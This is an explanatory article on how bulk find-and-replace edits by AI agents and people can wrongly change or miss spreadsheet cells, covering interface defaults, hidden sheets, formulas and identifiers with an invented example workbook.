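# Overbroad find-and-replace and pattern-based bulk edits in spreadsheets by AI agents

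## What a bulk replacement does to a workbook

A bulk replacement is a single command or script that changes every spreadsheet cell matching a given text or pattern. People and AI agents use it to update a name, code or year throughout a workbook, which is a file of one or more sheets. An AI agent is a system in which a language model receives a request in ordinary words and acts on the file by calling tools, running code or operating the screen. With one replacement, an agent can change hundreds of cells.

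A search matches characters, but the user's request depends on what those characters mean. The letters "hr" may stand for a department in one cell, be part of someone's name in the next, and refer to a sheet in a formula. A replacement changes all of these alike, and it can finish without an error even if the result is wrong. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) make the same point about generated code in *SheetAlign*, a framework for training small models to edit spreadsheets: a program may run successfully and still modify unintended cells. Such changes are hard to catch by eye in a large workbook. The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of agents on business data such as financial reports, average 11.8 worksheets and 593.5 cell modifications each.

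### What a cell contains

What a cell stores and what it displays can differ. Google's *Cells*, part of the documentation for programmers who work with Google Sheets, distinguishes the value the user entered, the calculated value, and the formatted value on the screen. In an example Google gives elsewhere, cell A1 contains 1.23, and cell A2 contains the formula =A1 and has a currency format. A program that reads A2 can get "$1.23", the number 1.23, or the stored formula text "=A1", depending on which it requests.

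Excel files store both a formula's text and its last calculated result. In an example from Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, the file records SUM(A1:A5) and the result 15 for cell A6. Replacements generally work on the formula text, so a search for "A1" would match this cell and a search for "15" would not, even though the sheet displays only 15. Dates can have the same mismatch. Google's interface represents them as serial numbers, so the year on the screen may not appear in the stored content.

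Microsoft's *Overview of formulas in Excel* lists four kinds of element that a formula can contain: functions, references, operators and constants. A reference gives a cell's location by column letter and row number, as in B2. If the cell is on another sheet, the sheet's name and an exclamation mark come first, so =HR!B4 fetches the content of B4 on the sheet named HR. A constant is a fixed number or text inside the formula, such as "HR" in =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR"), which counts the cells in column C of the Staff sheet that contain only HR. If the HR department is renamed, the constant in the second formula should change, but the reference in the first should change only if the sheet is renamed too. A search for "HR" would find both, along with ordinary references such as HR4, because HR is also the name of Excel's 226th column.

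Some cells contain identifiers, which are codes that name a record and must stay identical wherever they appear, such as employee or invoice numbers. The "HR" in employee number HR-2041 may come from a department's name, but a payroll file that uses the number to look up a person works only if the whole string is unchanged.

Lookups also depend on identical text. A lookup formula searches a list of keys for the content of one cell and returns the value beside the matching key. Excel's XLOOKUP function returns exact matches by default, according to Microsoft's overview. If somebody changes the text in the cell being looked up, the matching key has to change too.

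The list of keys is often on a hidden sheet, which has no visible tab. Microsoft's *Hide or Unhide worksheets* explains that other sheets can still refer to its data. Code can also set a sheet to xlSheetVeryHidden, which keeps it off the list in Excel's Unhide command. A script that works through every sheet in the file can change both kinds of hidden sheet, and a person who checks the edit by going through the tabs won't see those changes.

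### Four routes to the same edit

An agent can replace text by calling the spreadsheet program's replace function, running a script over the file, clicking through the replace dialog, or rewriting the cells itself.

According to Microsoft, Excel's Replace All function changes every occurrence of the search text, while Replace changes one occurrence at a time. An agent that works inside a spreadsheet program can call such a function from code. *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025) describes Microsoft's own spreadsheet agent, which writes and executes code and changes the workbook directly through Excel's APIs, the interfaces that Excel provides for programs. The approach suits Excel because its buttons already work this way. Microsoft's example is the "Create pivot table" button, which runs a few lines of code internally that a model could generate instead. The add-in described in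 Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* also works on the open workbook. It can work across several tabs and warns the user before it overwrites existing data.

A script can edit the file without a spreadsheet program. The usual tool is openpyxl, a Python library that reads and writes Excel files and by default reads a cell's formula rather than its last calculated result. Wang and colleagues have their models express every edit as openpyxl code. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code on financial workbooks, and these agents also build spreadsheets by writing and running code. For a replacement, a script of a few lines opens the file, goes through the sheets cell by cell, replaces the old text wherever it finds it, and saves. The only limits on which cells it changes are those the model wrote into it.

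The method closest to a person's is to click through the Find and Replace dialog. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate a computer through clicks and keystrokes and receive a screenshot after each action. In Excel, such an agent would press Ctrl+H, type the old and new text into two boxes and click Replace All. The matching depends on the dialog's settings, most of which Excel initially hides behind an Options button.

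When the agent rewrites the cells itself, the model reads them, composes the new content and writes it to specific addresses. The agent instructions in *GTA1* (2025) require this for changes to values or formulas in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, where the agent must always use a tool named set_cell_values. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that can call such tools, includes a similar tool for single cells. Rewriting cells this way is not strictly a bulk replacement, because no pattern selects the cells. The model can leave "Chris" alone because it recognizes a name. But it has to find and read every cell that needs the change, and it can mistype any cell it writes.

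Many agents have more than one of these routes, and either the designer or the model may choose between them. A prompt in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) assigns any data manipulation or bulk operation to an agent that writes code, and clicking and typing to an agent that works on the screen. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent separate tools for finding cells, inspecting ranges and filling in formulas, with free-form code for custom logic or as a fallback, and instructs it to plan the smallest necessary edit. Models that choose for themselves differ widely. When Chen and colleagues offered agents both the screen and the command line, Qwen3.5-27B took 15.0% of its steps through the command line and EvoCUA-32B took 0.15%. Their own model, after training on when to use each, took 64.0%. Given the same request to rename a department, one agent might write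 a short script while another makes a long series of clicks.

### A workbook with 100 matches

Suppose that a user gives an agent a workbook and the request "HR is now called People, update the workbook". The workbook is made up and its counts are invented, so they are no evidence of how common each kind of cell is in practice. It has four sheets:

- Staff lists the employees, with a column each for employee number, name, department and notes. The notes are ordinary text in cells.
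- Summary counts employees and adds up figures by department.
- HR contains the department's budget.
- Codes is a hidden sheet that pairs each department with a cost centre, the accounting code to which the firm charges its expenses. Every row of Staff looks up its cost centre there, with the department as the key.

In this workbook, 100 cells contain the letters "hr", in upper or lower case. These are the matched cells. Suppose also that the user wants to keep the employee numbers and the name of the budget sheet unchanged. The table shows what happens if the agent replaces every "hr" with "People".

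| Kind of cell | Number | Example before | Example after | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department in Staff | 34 | HR | People | Yes |
| Employee number | 34 | HR-2041 | People-2041 | No |
| Employee's name | 9 | Chris | CPeopleis | No |
| Note with a word such as "three" | 12 | three | tPeopleee | No |
| Summary formula with "HR" as its criterion | 4 | =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR") | =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"People") | Yes |
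| Formula that refers to the sheet HR | 6 | =HR!B4 | =People!B4 | No |
| Key in Codes | 1 | HR | People | Yes |

The intended cells are those that must change for the edit to meet the request. They include the 34 department cells and the four Summary formulas, which count or sum the rows whose department is "HR" and would otherwise match no rows after the change. The key in Codes must also change, because the 34 rows would otherwise look up "People" in a list that still has "HR". That makes 39 intended cells. The six formulas that refer to the budget sheet also contain "HR", but they must keep it because the sheet's name stays the same.

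Five other notes in Staff already contain the word "people". The replacement leaves them unchanged because they do not contain "hr". They become a problem only if somebody later tries to reverse the edit by replacing "People" with "HR", which could change these notes too.

### Overreach, underreach and how to measure them

A bulk replacement can cause overreach, where it changes matched cells that are not intended cells, or underreach, where it leaves intended cells unchanged. In the example, replacing every match produces overreach in 61 cells and no underreach. An agent that changes only the department column avoids overreach but leaves five intended cells unchanged: the four Summary formulas and the key in Codes.

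Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, use the terms over-editing and under-editing for the same two failures in office files generally. In one of their tasks, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved records imply 20,075,477. The workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions that rest on the figure all need correcting. An agent under-edits if it corrects only the workbook, and over-edits if it makes all of these corrections but also rewrites the raw source records. Wu and Wu stress that making as few edits as possible is not the whole aim, because the necessary changes may span several files. Similarly, in the example workbook, the change to the department column is incomplete without a change on a sheet that the user cannot see.

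Two ratios express how far an edit goes wrong in each direction:

edit precision = cells rightly changed ÷ all cells changed

edit recall = intended cells rightly changed ÷ all intended cells

A cell is rightly changed if it is an intended cell and its new content is correct. An intended cell that ends up with "Poeple" has been changed, but not rightly, so it lowers both precision and recall. Wang and colleagues use the same measures to reward models during training. They count the required edits that a program completed correctly, then divide by the number of edits it made to get precision and by the number of edits the task required to get recall.

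Replacing every match in the example changes 100 cells, 39 of them correctly, so its precision is 39%. It changes all 39 intended cells, so its recall is 100%, and someone who checked only whether the department had its new name everywhere would find nothing missing. Restricting the edit to the department column raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 34 ÷ 39, or about 87%.

Wang and colleagues also combine the two ratios into their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either ratio is low. It is about 56% for replacing every match and about 93% for replacing only those in the department column. The second figure overstates how well that edit worked, because the ratios weight every cell equally and one of the five cells the edit missed is the key on which the cost centres of all 34 HR employees depend.

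## How matching settings decide which cells change

The search for "HR" matched 100 cells in the example workbook because it accepted a match on any part of a cell and ignored case. With other settings, the same search matches as few as 34 cells. If an agent doesn't specify these settings, the defaults of the interface it calls determine which cells change, and those defaults differ considerably between interfaces.

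### Partial matches and case

A partial match finds the search text anywhere in a cell, while a whole-cell match finds only cells that contain that text and nothing else. Excel's Replace dialog has one checkbox for whole-cell matching, "Match entire cell contents", and another for case. In code, the usual counterpart is replaceAll, which is available in Office Scripts, which automate Excel from inside the program, and in Office.js, the library for Excel add-ins. According to Microsoft's *ExcelScript.ReplaceCriteria interface*, replaceAll accepts partial matches and ignores case by default, so "cat" also matches "caterpillar" and "scatter".

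Microsoft gives two sample scripts. One replaces "ok" with "okay" in a column where some cells contain "OK" and others "okay". It requires whole-cell matches, because a partial match would also find the "ok" in "okay" and produce "okayay". The other replaces "NA" with "North America" wherever it occurs in a cell, and matches case so that "navigate" stays unchanged. Matching case doesn't protect words in capitals, so the second script would still match "NASA", a heading such as "FINANCE", and the formula =NA(), which people enter to mark a missing value.

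For a request like the one about HR, a match on whole words would be more useful than either option, but Excel's dialog doesn't offer one, and neither does Calc in LibreOffice or the older OpenOffice. A user complained in Apache OpenOffice's *Find & replace without "whole words only"* that the word processor's "Whole words only" box becomes "Entire cells" in Calc. The naming can also mislead an agent that writes code, because the SearchWords property in Calc's programming interface searches for whole cells, according to a comment in the sample code of Apache OpenOffice's *Search and Replace*.

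### Settings left over from an earlier search

Range.Replace is the find-and-replace method in VBA, Excel's macro language. According to Microsoft, Excel saves four of the method's settings each time it runs, including whether to match all or part of a cell's contents and whether to match case. If the next call omits these settings, Excel uses the saved values. The Find dialog shares these values, so a user's manual search can change what a macro does later. Microsoft advises setting all four explicitly every time.

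Suppose that an agent runs this line on the example workbook:

Worksheets("Staff").Cells.Replace "HR", "People"

The line changes 89 cells on the Staff sheet if the last search allowed partial matches and ignored case. It changes 68 if that search allowed partial matches but was case-sensitive, and 34 if it required whole-cell matches. Range.Replace returns only true or false, so the agent can't tell from the result which of these happened.

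### Range, sheet or workbook

Excel for Windows can search the current sheet or the whole workbook. Collabora's *Finding and Replacing in Calc*, a help page for an office suite based on LibreOffice, explains that Calc searches only the current sheet unless the user ticks "All sheets". A separate box limits the search to the current selection. LibreOffice's *Wrong replace behaviour with Find & Replace window open* (2015) quotes a user who selected a range and assumed the replacement would stay within it. The user lost two days' work before noticing it had covered the whole sheet.

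In the Google Sheets API, which programs use to edit Google's spreadsheets, a find-and-replace request specifies where it applies. Google's *Class FindReplaceRequest* lists three options: a range, a single sheet or all sheets. *Actualizar hojas de cálculo*, the Spanish edition of Google's guide to updating spreadsheets, gives sample code in seven programming languages. All seven versions set allSheets to true, and none sets an option for matching case or whole cells. An agent that copies the sample and fills in the old and new text therefore applies the replacement to every sheet. A comment in one version advises that writing values to a chosen range is more appropriate in most cases.

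A replace call may change cells outside the range it was given. Smolin's *Range.Replace() problems in all Excel versions* describes a case in which a developer called Range.Replace on one cell and the method worked through the whole sheet. Smolin reproduced the problem and found that a setting in the Find dialog also influenced it. Microsoft's reference for Range.Replace doesn't mention this behavior, so it remains a user report. But Microsoft's *Excel.Range class* documents the same rule for the find function in Office.js, which stays within a range of two or more cells but searches the entire sheet if the range is a single cell. The search bar in Excel for Mac also searches the whole sheet when one cell is selected. The report is therefore plausible. Smolin's workaround for changing a single cell is to write to it directly.

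According to a LibreOffice bug report (2018), a Calc script collected two ranges, A1:B2 on one sheet and B3:C4 on another, and called replaceAll on the collection. Calc replaced the text in both ranges on both sheets, so it changed four blocks of cells instead of two.

### Hidden sheets, hidden rows and filters

Whether a replacement reaches hidden content is poorly documented, and much of the evidence comes from users. In *Find & Replace Text for Hidden Tabs*, mflatt23 describes wanting to reword one question throughout a workbook with a separate sheet for each of more than 150 companies, and reports that Excel's dialog changed only the visible sheets. Microsoft's instructions for the dialog list "Workbook" as a scope but don't mention hidden sheets, so this finding rests on a user's report.

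A script reaches hidden worksheets, because the list of worksheets that a VBA macro, an Office Script or an openpyxl script loops over includes them. If the users' reports are right, replacing "hr" across the example workbook would change 100 cells through a script but 99 through the dialog, which would miss the key in the hidden Codes sheet.

Excel apparently treats rows hidden by hand differently from rows hidden by a filter. *Find cells hidden by filter* (ecovonrein, 2023) reports that Find locates text in a manually hidden row but not in a filtered-out one, and that the VBA version has the same limit. The workaround was to clear all filters before searching. The report is about finding, but a replacement that relies on the same search would leave filtered-out rows unchanged.

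Calc's developers made the same distinction deliberately. In Apache OpenOffice's *Find may not find hits in rows hidden by filter*, users asked for Calc to stop finding text in filtered-out rows. Another participant objected that a macro meant to change every "XXX" to "YYY" would then miss some if a user had left a filter on. The resulting change, ooo-build's *sc/inc sc/source*, added code to skip filtered rows and a SearchFiltered property that let programs control this behavior. LibreOffice inherited much of this code. It still finds text in hidden rows and columns but, according to a LibreOffice bug report, doesn't show the cell it has found.

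A filter is a likely reason for an agent's replacement to miss cells, since a person may have saved the file with one switched on. If the Staff sheet were filtered to show only the London office, for example, a replacement through Excel's own functions might rename the department only for London staff.

### Formula text or displayed result

Excel's Find tab lets the user search formulas, values, notes or comments, but Microsoft says the Replace tab offers only formulas. With this setting, Excel searches the stored text of ordinary cells as well as formulas. The Range.Replace method also edits formula text, and Microsoft's example uses it to change every SIN function in a column to COS.

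Calc's find-and-replace dialog can search either formulas or displayed values. It searches formulas by default, as a user named Lynch pointed out on a LibreOffice mailing list in 2021. With that setting, a search for SUM finds both the formula =SUM(A1:A6) and a cell containing the text "SUMMARY", according to Apache OpenOffice's *Finding and replacing in Calc*.

Google's two interfaces have more cautious settings for searching formulas. In a Sheets API request, setting the includeFormulas field to false makes the search skip formula cells. According to Google, TextFinder, the search tool in its scripting language Apps Script, compares the search text with a formula cell's displayed value unless the script sets it to search formula text.

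The ten formulas that contain "HR" in the example workbook all display numbers, so a default TextFinder search skips them and matches 90 cells instead of 100. That protects the six references to the budget sheet but leaves the four Summary formulas counting a department that no longer exists under that name. Precision stays at 39%, and recall drops to 90%. Google's sample code, which omits includeFormulas, probably gives the same result. Google doesn't list a default for that field, but its interfaces normally treat an omitted true-or-false field as false.

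Whether find and replace works inside formulas in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program, has varied by version. The Numbers '09 manual describes a search and replacement that does. In version 3.2, according to the guide *Find and replace text*, Numbers searches only displayed results and can't replace text in a cell that contains a formula. The current guide for the web version, *Söka och ersätta text i Numbers för iCloud*, doesn't mention formula cells. In March 2025, a user in the forum thread *Can Apple Script find/replace for conditions in formulas within cells?* still needed a script to replace text in formulas. ChatGPT wrote one that went through 400 cells and replaced a condition in their formulas. The user found the new formula "letter perfect", but every changed cell showed an error because Numbers could not read the column addresses in the new text.

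In *Excel Script ReplaceAll ignore formulas*, a discussion started by djmitz6 (2024), another user suggested a way to leave formulas unchanged in Office Scripts by selecting only the cells that hold constants on each sheet and calling replaceAll on those.

### Scripts that write values back

Some scripts don't call a replacement function. They read a block of cells into memory, change the text there and write the block back. In Office.js, the `values` property holds the cells' results, and the `formulas` property holds the formula text, or the plain value where a cell has no formula. If a script reads `values` and writes them back, every formula in the block becomes a constant.

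In the example, a Summary formula that counts 34 HR employees would become the number 34, which is correct on the day of the edit but would not update when somebody joins the department. On the Staff sheet, the lookups that fetch each employee's cost centre would become fixed codes. None of those lookups contains "hr", so a count of the 100 matched cells would not include them. Reading and writing the formulas property avoids the problem.

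By default, openpyxl reads formula text, but a script that sets data_only to true reads the last calculated results instead. If the script then saves the workbook under the same name, it overwrites the formulas. pandas, a Python library for analyzing tables, always loads results from an Excel file, so a script that loads a sheet with pandas and writes it back loses the formulas.

A script can also remove formulas intentionally. djmitz6's script overwrote a sheet with its values before replacing text, because the data was going to a database that didn't need formulas.

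### Wildcards and regular expressions

Excel's find-and-replace dialog gives three characters a special meaning. A question mark matches any single character, an asterisk matches any number of characters, and a tilde before either one makes it literal. In Microsoft's examples, s*d finds "sad" and "started", and fy91~? finds "fy91?". If an agent forgets the tilde and replaces * with nothing to remove a footnote asterisk, the search matches the content of every non-empty cell, and the replacement can erase it. Replacing HR* with "People" turns HR-2041 into "People", because the asterisk matches the rest of the cell.

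A regular expression is a more detailed pattern of this kind. Calc, the Sheets API, TextFinder and Python all support regular expressions, while the only patterns Microsoft lists for Excel's dialog are wildcards. In Google's example, the pattern is `o.* (.*)` and the replacement is `$1 Rocks`. In a cell with "Google Sheets", the match starts at the first "o" and continues through the space. The brackets capture the rest, "Sheets", which `$1` puts into the replacement. Only the matched text is replaced, so the initial "G" stays and the cell becomes "GSheets Rocks".

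Regular expressions also allow whole-word searches. The code \b marks a word boundary, a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character or the start or end of the text. \bHR\b doesn't match "Chris" or "three", but it does match the "HR" in HR-2041, in =HR!B4 and between quotation marks in a COUNTIF formula, because none of the characters next to "HR" is a letter, digit or underscore. It doesn't match the cell reference HR4, which has no boundary between the letters and the digit, but it does match the "HR" in $HR$4, the form that keeps a reference from changing when the formula is copied.

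### The two replace functions in pandas

Agents that write Python can choose between two pandas functions with similar names and opposite defaults. The `replace` function works on a table or a column and matches whole values. In pandas's own example, replacing "b" with "z" leaves the text "a b c" unchanged. The `str.replace` function works on one column of text and changes every occurrence inside each value.

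On the Staff sheet, replace("HR", "People") changes 34 cells. Adding regex=True makes pandas treat "HR" as a regular expression and replace it inside values in all columns. The call then changes 68 cells, because it also changes the employee numbers.

The default for pandas' str.replace has changed. Version 1.4.2 treated the search text as a regular expression unless the code specified otherwise, so "f." matched the first two letters of both "foo" and "fuz". Current versions search for the literal characters, as plus2net's *Pandas str.replace()* explains, so "f." matches neither word. Code that a model learned from older examples can therefore match different cells on a newer installation.

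Regular expressions in pandas apply only to text, so a year or code stored as a number stays as it is. Searching for the number itself works, but it changes that number everywhere in the table. plus2net illustrates this with exam marks and advises limiting such a correction to the intended column. When an agent makes several replacements in one call, pandas applies them in order, each to the result of the one before. For example, if an agent uses patterns to move every year forward, 2024 to 2025 and 2025 to 2026, a cell with the text "2024-2025" first becomes "2025-2025" and then "2026-2026".

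### What each interface reports afterwards

The Sheets API returns the most informative response. Google's *Class FindReplaceResponse* lists separate counts for the formula cells, other cells, rows, sheets and occurrences that changed. Occurrences can outnumber cells. For example, replacing "e" with "o" turns "Google Sheets" into "Googlo Shoots", which counts as three occurrences in one cell. If an agent replaced every "hr" in the example and included formulas, the response would show ten changed formulas when only four needed changing, which might prompt a closer look. But the API returns these counts only after the edit, and six of the seven versions of Google's sample code print only the number of occurrences.

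TextFinder returns the number of occurrences, which Google warns may differ from the number of cells. Office.js returns the number of replacements but doesn't specify whether two in the same cell count once or twice. Excel's dialog shows a total in a message, which an agent that works on the screen has to read from a screenshot. In OpenOffice Calc, Replace All shows nothing unless it finds no match, as Mohawk complained in *No change count from Calc's Find & Replace*. LibreOffice's *XReplaceable.idl* specifies that programs get a number back.

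The table compares the interfaces. "Any case" means that the search ignores case.

| Interface | Match by default | Scope | Formula text | Hidden content | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel's Replace dialog | Partial, any case, or the last settings used | Sheet or workbook | Yes | Skips hidden sheets and filtered rows, reaches hidden rows (user reports) | A total in a message |
| VBA Range.Replace | Last saved settings | The range; for one cell, possibly the sheet (user report) | Yes | A loop reaches hidden sheets; filtered rows missed (user report on Find) | True or false |
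| replaceAll in Office Scripts and Office.js | Partial, any case | The range or sheet | Yes | A loop reaches hidden sheets; rows not documented | Number of replacements |
| Google Sheets API | None stated; partial and any case if omitted fields count as false | Range, sheet or all sheets | Only with includeFormulas | All sheets, with no stated exception | Formula cells, other cells, rows, sheets, occurrences |
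| Google's TextFinder | Partial, any case | Range, sheet or spreadsheet | Only on request; otherwise displayed value | Not documented | Occurrences |
| LibreOffice Calc | Partial, any case | Current sheet in the dialog | Yes | Reaches hidden rows, skips filtered rows | A number, for programs |
| openpyxl script | Partial, exact case with Python's ordinary text replacement | Whatever the loop covers | Yes | Everything the loop covers | Nothing, unless the script counts |
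| pandas replace | Whole value, exact case | The loaded table | No, results only | Included in any sheet it loads | The new table, no count |
| pandas str.replace | Partial, exact case | One column | No, results only | Included in any sheet it loads | The new column, no count |

### The example under five settings

The second table shows the results when an agent replaces "HR" with "People" in the example workbook under five settings. All five runs edit formula text where it matches, and the first four cover every sheet, including the hidden one. As before, 39 cells need to change.

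| Setting | Cells matched | Rightly changed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, any case | 100 | 39 | 39% | 100% |
| Partial, case-sensitive | 79 | 39 | 49% | 100% |
| Regular expression \bHR\b, case-sensitive | 79 | 39 | 49% | 100% |
| Whole-cell, all sheets | 35 | 35 | 100% | 90% |
| Whole-cell, department column only | 34 | 34 | 100% | 87% |

Matching case excludes 21 cells that should not change, the nine names and the twelve notes. The regular expression matches the same 79 cells, because the employee numbers, the criteria in the Summary formulas and the references to the budget sheet all have a word boundary on each side of "HR".

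Whole-cell matching prevents all the unintended changes, but it also misses the four Summary formulas, where "HR" is only part of the cell's content. The last two settings differ by one cell, the key in Codes. If Excel's dialog does skip hidden sheets, a whole-cell replacement through the dialog would miss that key even with the scope set to the workbook, so it would do no better than a replacement limited to the department column.

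None of the five settings matches exactly the 39 intended cells. An agent can change those cells in two steps, by running a whole-cell replacement on all sheets and then editing the four Summary formulas separately. A longer pattern, `\bHR\b(?![-!])`, would change them in one step. It skips any "HR" directly before a hyphen or an exclamation mark, which excludes the employee numbers and the sheet references. But to write it, the agent must already know that the workbook contains both and that the user wants to keep them.

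## Which wrong cells are hit, and how the damage shows

Replacing every "hr" with "People" wrongly changes 61 cells in the example workbook. "CPeopleis" is obviously a mistake, but "People-2041" looks like an ordinary employee number. Some formulas that depend on the changed cells show an error code such as #N/A, others drop to zero, and others return a wrong but believable number. Cells that the replacement should have changed but missed can have the same effects.

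### Parts of words and names

Partial matches produced words like "CPeopleis" long before AI agents edited spreadsheets. Language Log's *It was as if a light had been Nookd…* describes a 2012 case in which a publisher replaced every "kindle" with "Nook" in an edition of *War and Peace* for the Nook, Barnes & Noble's e-reader. A light "kindled" in a lantern became "Nookd". The publisher had probably converted an edition made for Amazon's Kindle and meant to change only the advertising for its own products. The reader who discovered the error took the first "Nookd" for a software glitch and checked a printed copy only when he saw the word a third time.

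Matching whole words does not always help. One commenter on the post used to copy-edit engineering reports in which "login" was wrong as a verb but right as a noun and as text for a computer program, so the commenter had to check each instance.

A garbled word causes no error by itself, so somebody has to read the cell to find it. Even reading the cell may not reveal the damage if the result is an ordinary word or number. For example, when an agent changes grade 5 to grade 6 with a partial match, a 15 in the same column becomes 16.

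### Cell references

Not Just Numbers (2014), a blog about Excel, recommends Replace for pointing many formulas at a different cell, but warns that it is a simple text replacement. Replacing A1 with B3 also turns A113 into B313, and it misses $A$1. All of this can happen in one formula:

Before: =A1+A10+AA1+$A$1

After: =B3+B30+AB3+$A$1

Only the first reference changed as intended. A10 became B30 and AA1 became AB3 because both contain "A1". $A$1 stayed the same because a dollar sign separates the letter from the number. The new references are all valid, so Excel displays a sum and no error. If B30 and AB3 are empty, they add nothing to the sum.

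Ranges can shrink in the same way. Steve 1962, a forum user, wanted to change C4:C49 to C3:C49 by replacing 4 with 3, and got C3:C39. A total over that range leaves out the last ten rows.

A replacement meant for data can also damage references in formulas. DQR demonstrates this in *"Search & Replace" Shock* with a sheet where A1 contains 1 and A2 contains =1+A1. Replacing 1 with 5 throughout the sheet changes the formula to =5+A5, and because A5 is empty, A2 displays 5 instead of the expected 6. DQR discovered the problem after replacing every "99" in a data sheet with a code for missing values, which also changed the formula that averaged row 99. The results looked wrong only at the end of a long session of data entry, when undoing the replacement would have meant undoing the later work too. People in DQR's office used Replace every day, but none of them had known that it edits formulas.

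Removing text can turn a reference into a constant. In *Find/replace by default within formula*, allart reports that replacing "A" with nothing in OpenOffice Calc changed =A2 to =2. The cell then displays 2, whatever A2 contains.

Excel may also swap the two ends of a range reference after a replacement, which makes the change harder to trace. According to a reply in *Find and replace mystery* (2025), when a replacement turns $AG$23:$AG$34 into $AG$43:$AG$34, the rows are out of order, so Excel rewrites the range as $AG$34:$AG$43. To the user, it looked as if Excel had inserted 34 instead of 43.

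Damage to a function's name is easier to spot. In *Find and Replacing Characters in a Formula*, a user who tried to change references beginning with "su" also hit the SUM function. Replacing every D with E to change the column turns =AND(D2>0,D3>0) into =ANE(E2>0,E3>0). Excel has no ANE function, so the cell displays a #NAME? error.

### Sheet names in formulas

After the replacement, the six references to the budget sheet, such as =People!B4, point to a sheet that doesn't exist, because the tab is still named HR. Excel then treats them as references to another file. Steve's forum post *TIP* describes the case of a user who has =John!A1 and similar formulas in 1,000 cells and means to replace "John" with "Paul", another sheet, but types "Pauk". Excel opens an "Update Values" window for every formula to ask for the missing file. Steve found no way to cancel them all at once.

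An agent that clicks through Excel would therefore have to handle a series of these windows. A script that edits the file without Excel gets no such warning, and the bad references stay in the file until somebody opens it. They are then likely to show up as #REF! errors, which appear when a formula refers to an invalid cell, according to Microsoft's *How to correct a #REF! error*.

The outcome would be worse if the workbook already had a sheet named People, perhaps containing staff survey results. The formula =People!B4 would then fetch the value in B4 on that sheet, and the budget figure would change without an error.

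Renaming the tab itself is safe because Excel updates the formulas that refer to it (Wyatt, *Unbreakable Formula References to Worksheets*). If the user had wanted a new name for the budget sheet too, the agent could have renamed the tab and left the six formulas alone. The Apache Software Foundation's *XSSFFormulaUtils* describes how a Java library updates formulas when a sheet is renamed. The library splits every formula into parts, changes the parts that refer to the sheet, and puts the formula back together. It also updates charts and named ranges, which are cells or groups of cells that a formula can refer to by name. The name of an employee called Chris isn't a sheet reference, so this method can't change it.

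When someone renames a sheet, Excel does not update formulas that store the sheet's name as text. The INDIRECT function turns text into a reference, so =INDIRECT("HR!B4") would still point to HR afterward. Wyatt suggests putting the sheet's name in its own cell and having the formula read it from there.

Renaming a sheet with a script is also riskier than renaming it in Excel. In *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl*, Shukla (2025) asked why formulas still pointed to the old range after a row was inserted. Charlie Clark, the library's maintainer, replied that openpyxl doesn't track relationships between formulas and never will. The same limit should apply when a script renames a sheet through openpyxl, so the script has to update the references itself.

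Code that does update references can wrongly change sheet names that look like cell addresses. SrwLucas (2024), in *Incorrect Handling of Sheet Names Resembling Cell Addresses in Formulas*, reported such a bug in PhpSpreadsheet, a PHP spreadsheet library. After the user inserted a column, the library changed 'F1 (SETTINGS)'!A1:B1 to 'G1 (SETTINGS)'!A1:B1, because its regular expression matched the "F1" in the sheet's name as a cell reference. A developer fixed the bug by replacing sheet names with placeholder characters before the search and restoring them afterwards. An agent that writes its own pattern for cell references could easily make the same mistake.

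### Criteria inside formulas

If an agent changes only the department column, the four Summary formulas still search for "HR". The result of =COUNTIF(Staff!C:C,"HR") drops from 34 to 0. Excel shows no error, because 0 is the correct count of cells containing "HR".

Sums behave in the same way. Excel's SUMIFS function adds the figures in rows that meet all the given conditions, and it returns zero if no row does, according to a reply in *Multiple criteria in SUMIFS returning 0.00* (2022). Microsoft's *SUMIFS function* lists an unexpected 0 as a common problem and advises checking that text criteria are in quotation marks. The criteria in the example already are, so an agent that followed this advice would not find the cause.

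A headcount of 0 for a department with 34 employees is easy to question, but the same error is harder to spot in a company total that has fallen by 34. A formula that divides the department's costs by its headcount would return #DIV/0!, which might be the first thing anyone notices.

Some criteria exclude a value. Microsoft gives the example "<>Bananas", which leaves bananas out of a sum. If a Summary formula used "<>HR" to total salaries outside HR, it would include the 34 renamed employees after the edit. The total would be too high, and no zero would appear to suggest a problem.

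An incomplete replacement can also produce a believable count. If a filter limited the edit to the London staff, who are 14 of the 34 employees, a formula that counts "HR" would show 20 and one that counts "People" would show 14.

### Identifiers

Changing HR-2041 to People-2041 causes no visible problem on the Staff sheet. All 34 employee numbers change the same way, so they remain unique and sort together. The damage appears when somebody compares the workbook with a file that still has the old numbers.

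If the payroll file looks up HR-2041 in the edited workbook, it gets #N/A. Microsoft's *How to correct a #N/A error* says the most common cause of this error is a lookup value that the formula can't find. The error is visible, but it appears in a different file, perhaps weeks later, and the person who sees it may not know about the edit.

The error may not appear. Microsoft suggests wrapping such a formula in IFERROR, which can display 0 instead of an error. If the payroll file does this for a bonus or allowance, an employee whose number no longer matches gets 0 for that item.

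A replacement can also create an identifier that already belongs to something else. If an employee already had the number People-2041, two people would now share it. A lookup would normally return the first, and a sum by employee number would combine their figures.

### Hidden lookup tables

If the agent changes the department from "HR" to "People" in the Staff sheet but leaves "HR" as the key in the Codes sheet, all 34 cost-centre lookups return #N/A. The errors are easy to see, but their cause is not visible because the Codes sheet is hidden.

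Errors in these cells can also affect other formulas. Microsoft gives an example of a total that becomes #N/A because some of the cells it adds contain that error. The damage is less noticeable in a SUMIFS formula that adds salaries by cost centre. It leaves out the 34 rows because their cost centres no longer match its criterion, and it may display 0.

Whether #N/A appears depends on the lookup function. XLOOKUP requires an exact match by default, but the older VLOOKUP accepts an approximate one unless the formula specifies otherwise. If a key is missing from a sorted list, an approximate match uses the last key that comes before it. If Codes lists Finance, HR, Marketing, Operations and Sales, a search for "People" matches Operations. All 34 employees then get the cost centre for Operations, and their salaries go to the wrong budget. Microsoft's example is a price list in which an approximate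 match returns the wrong price for a pear.

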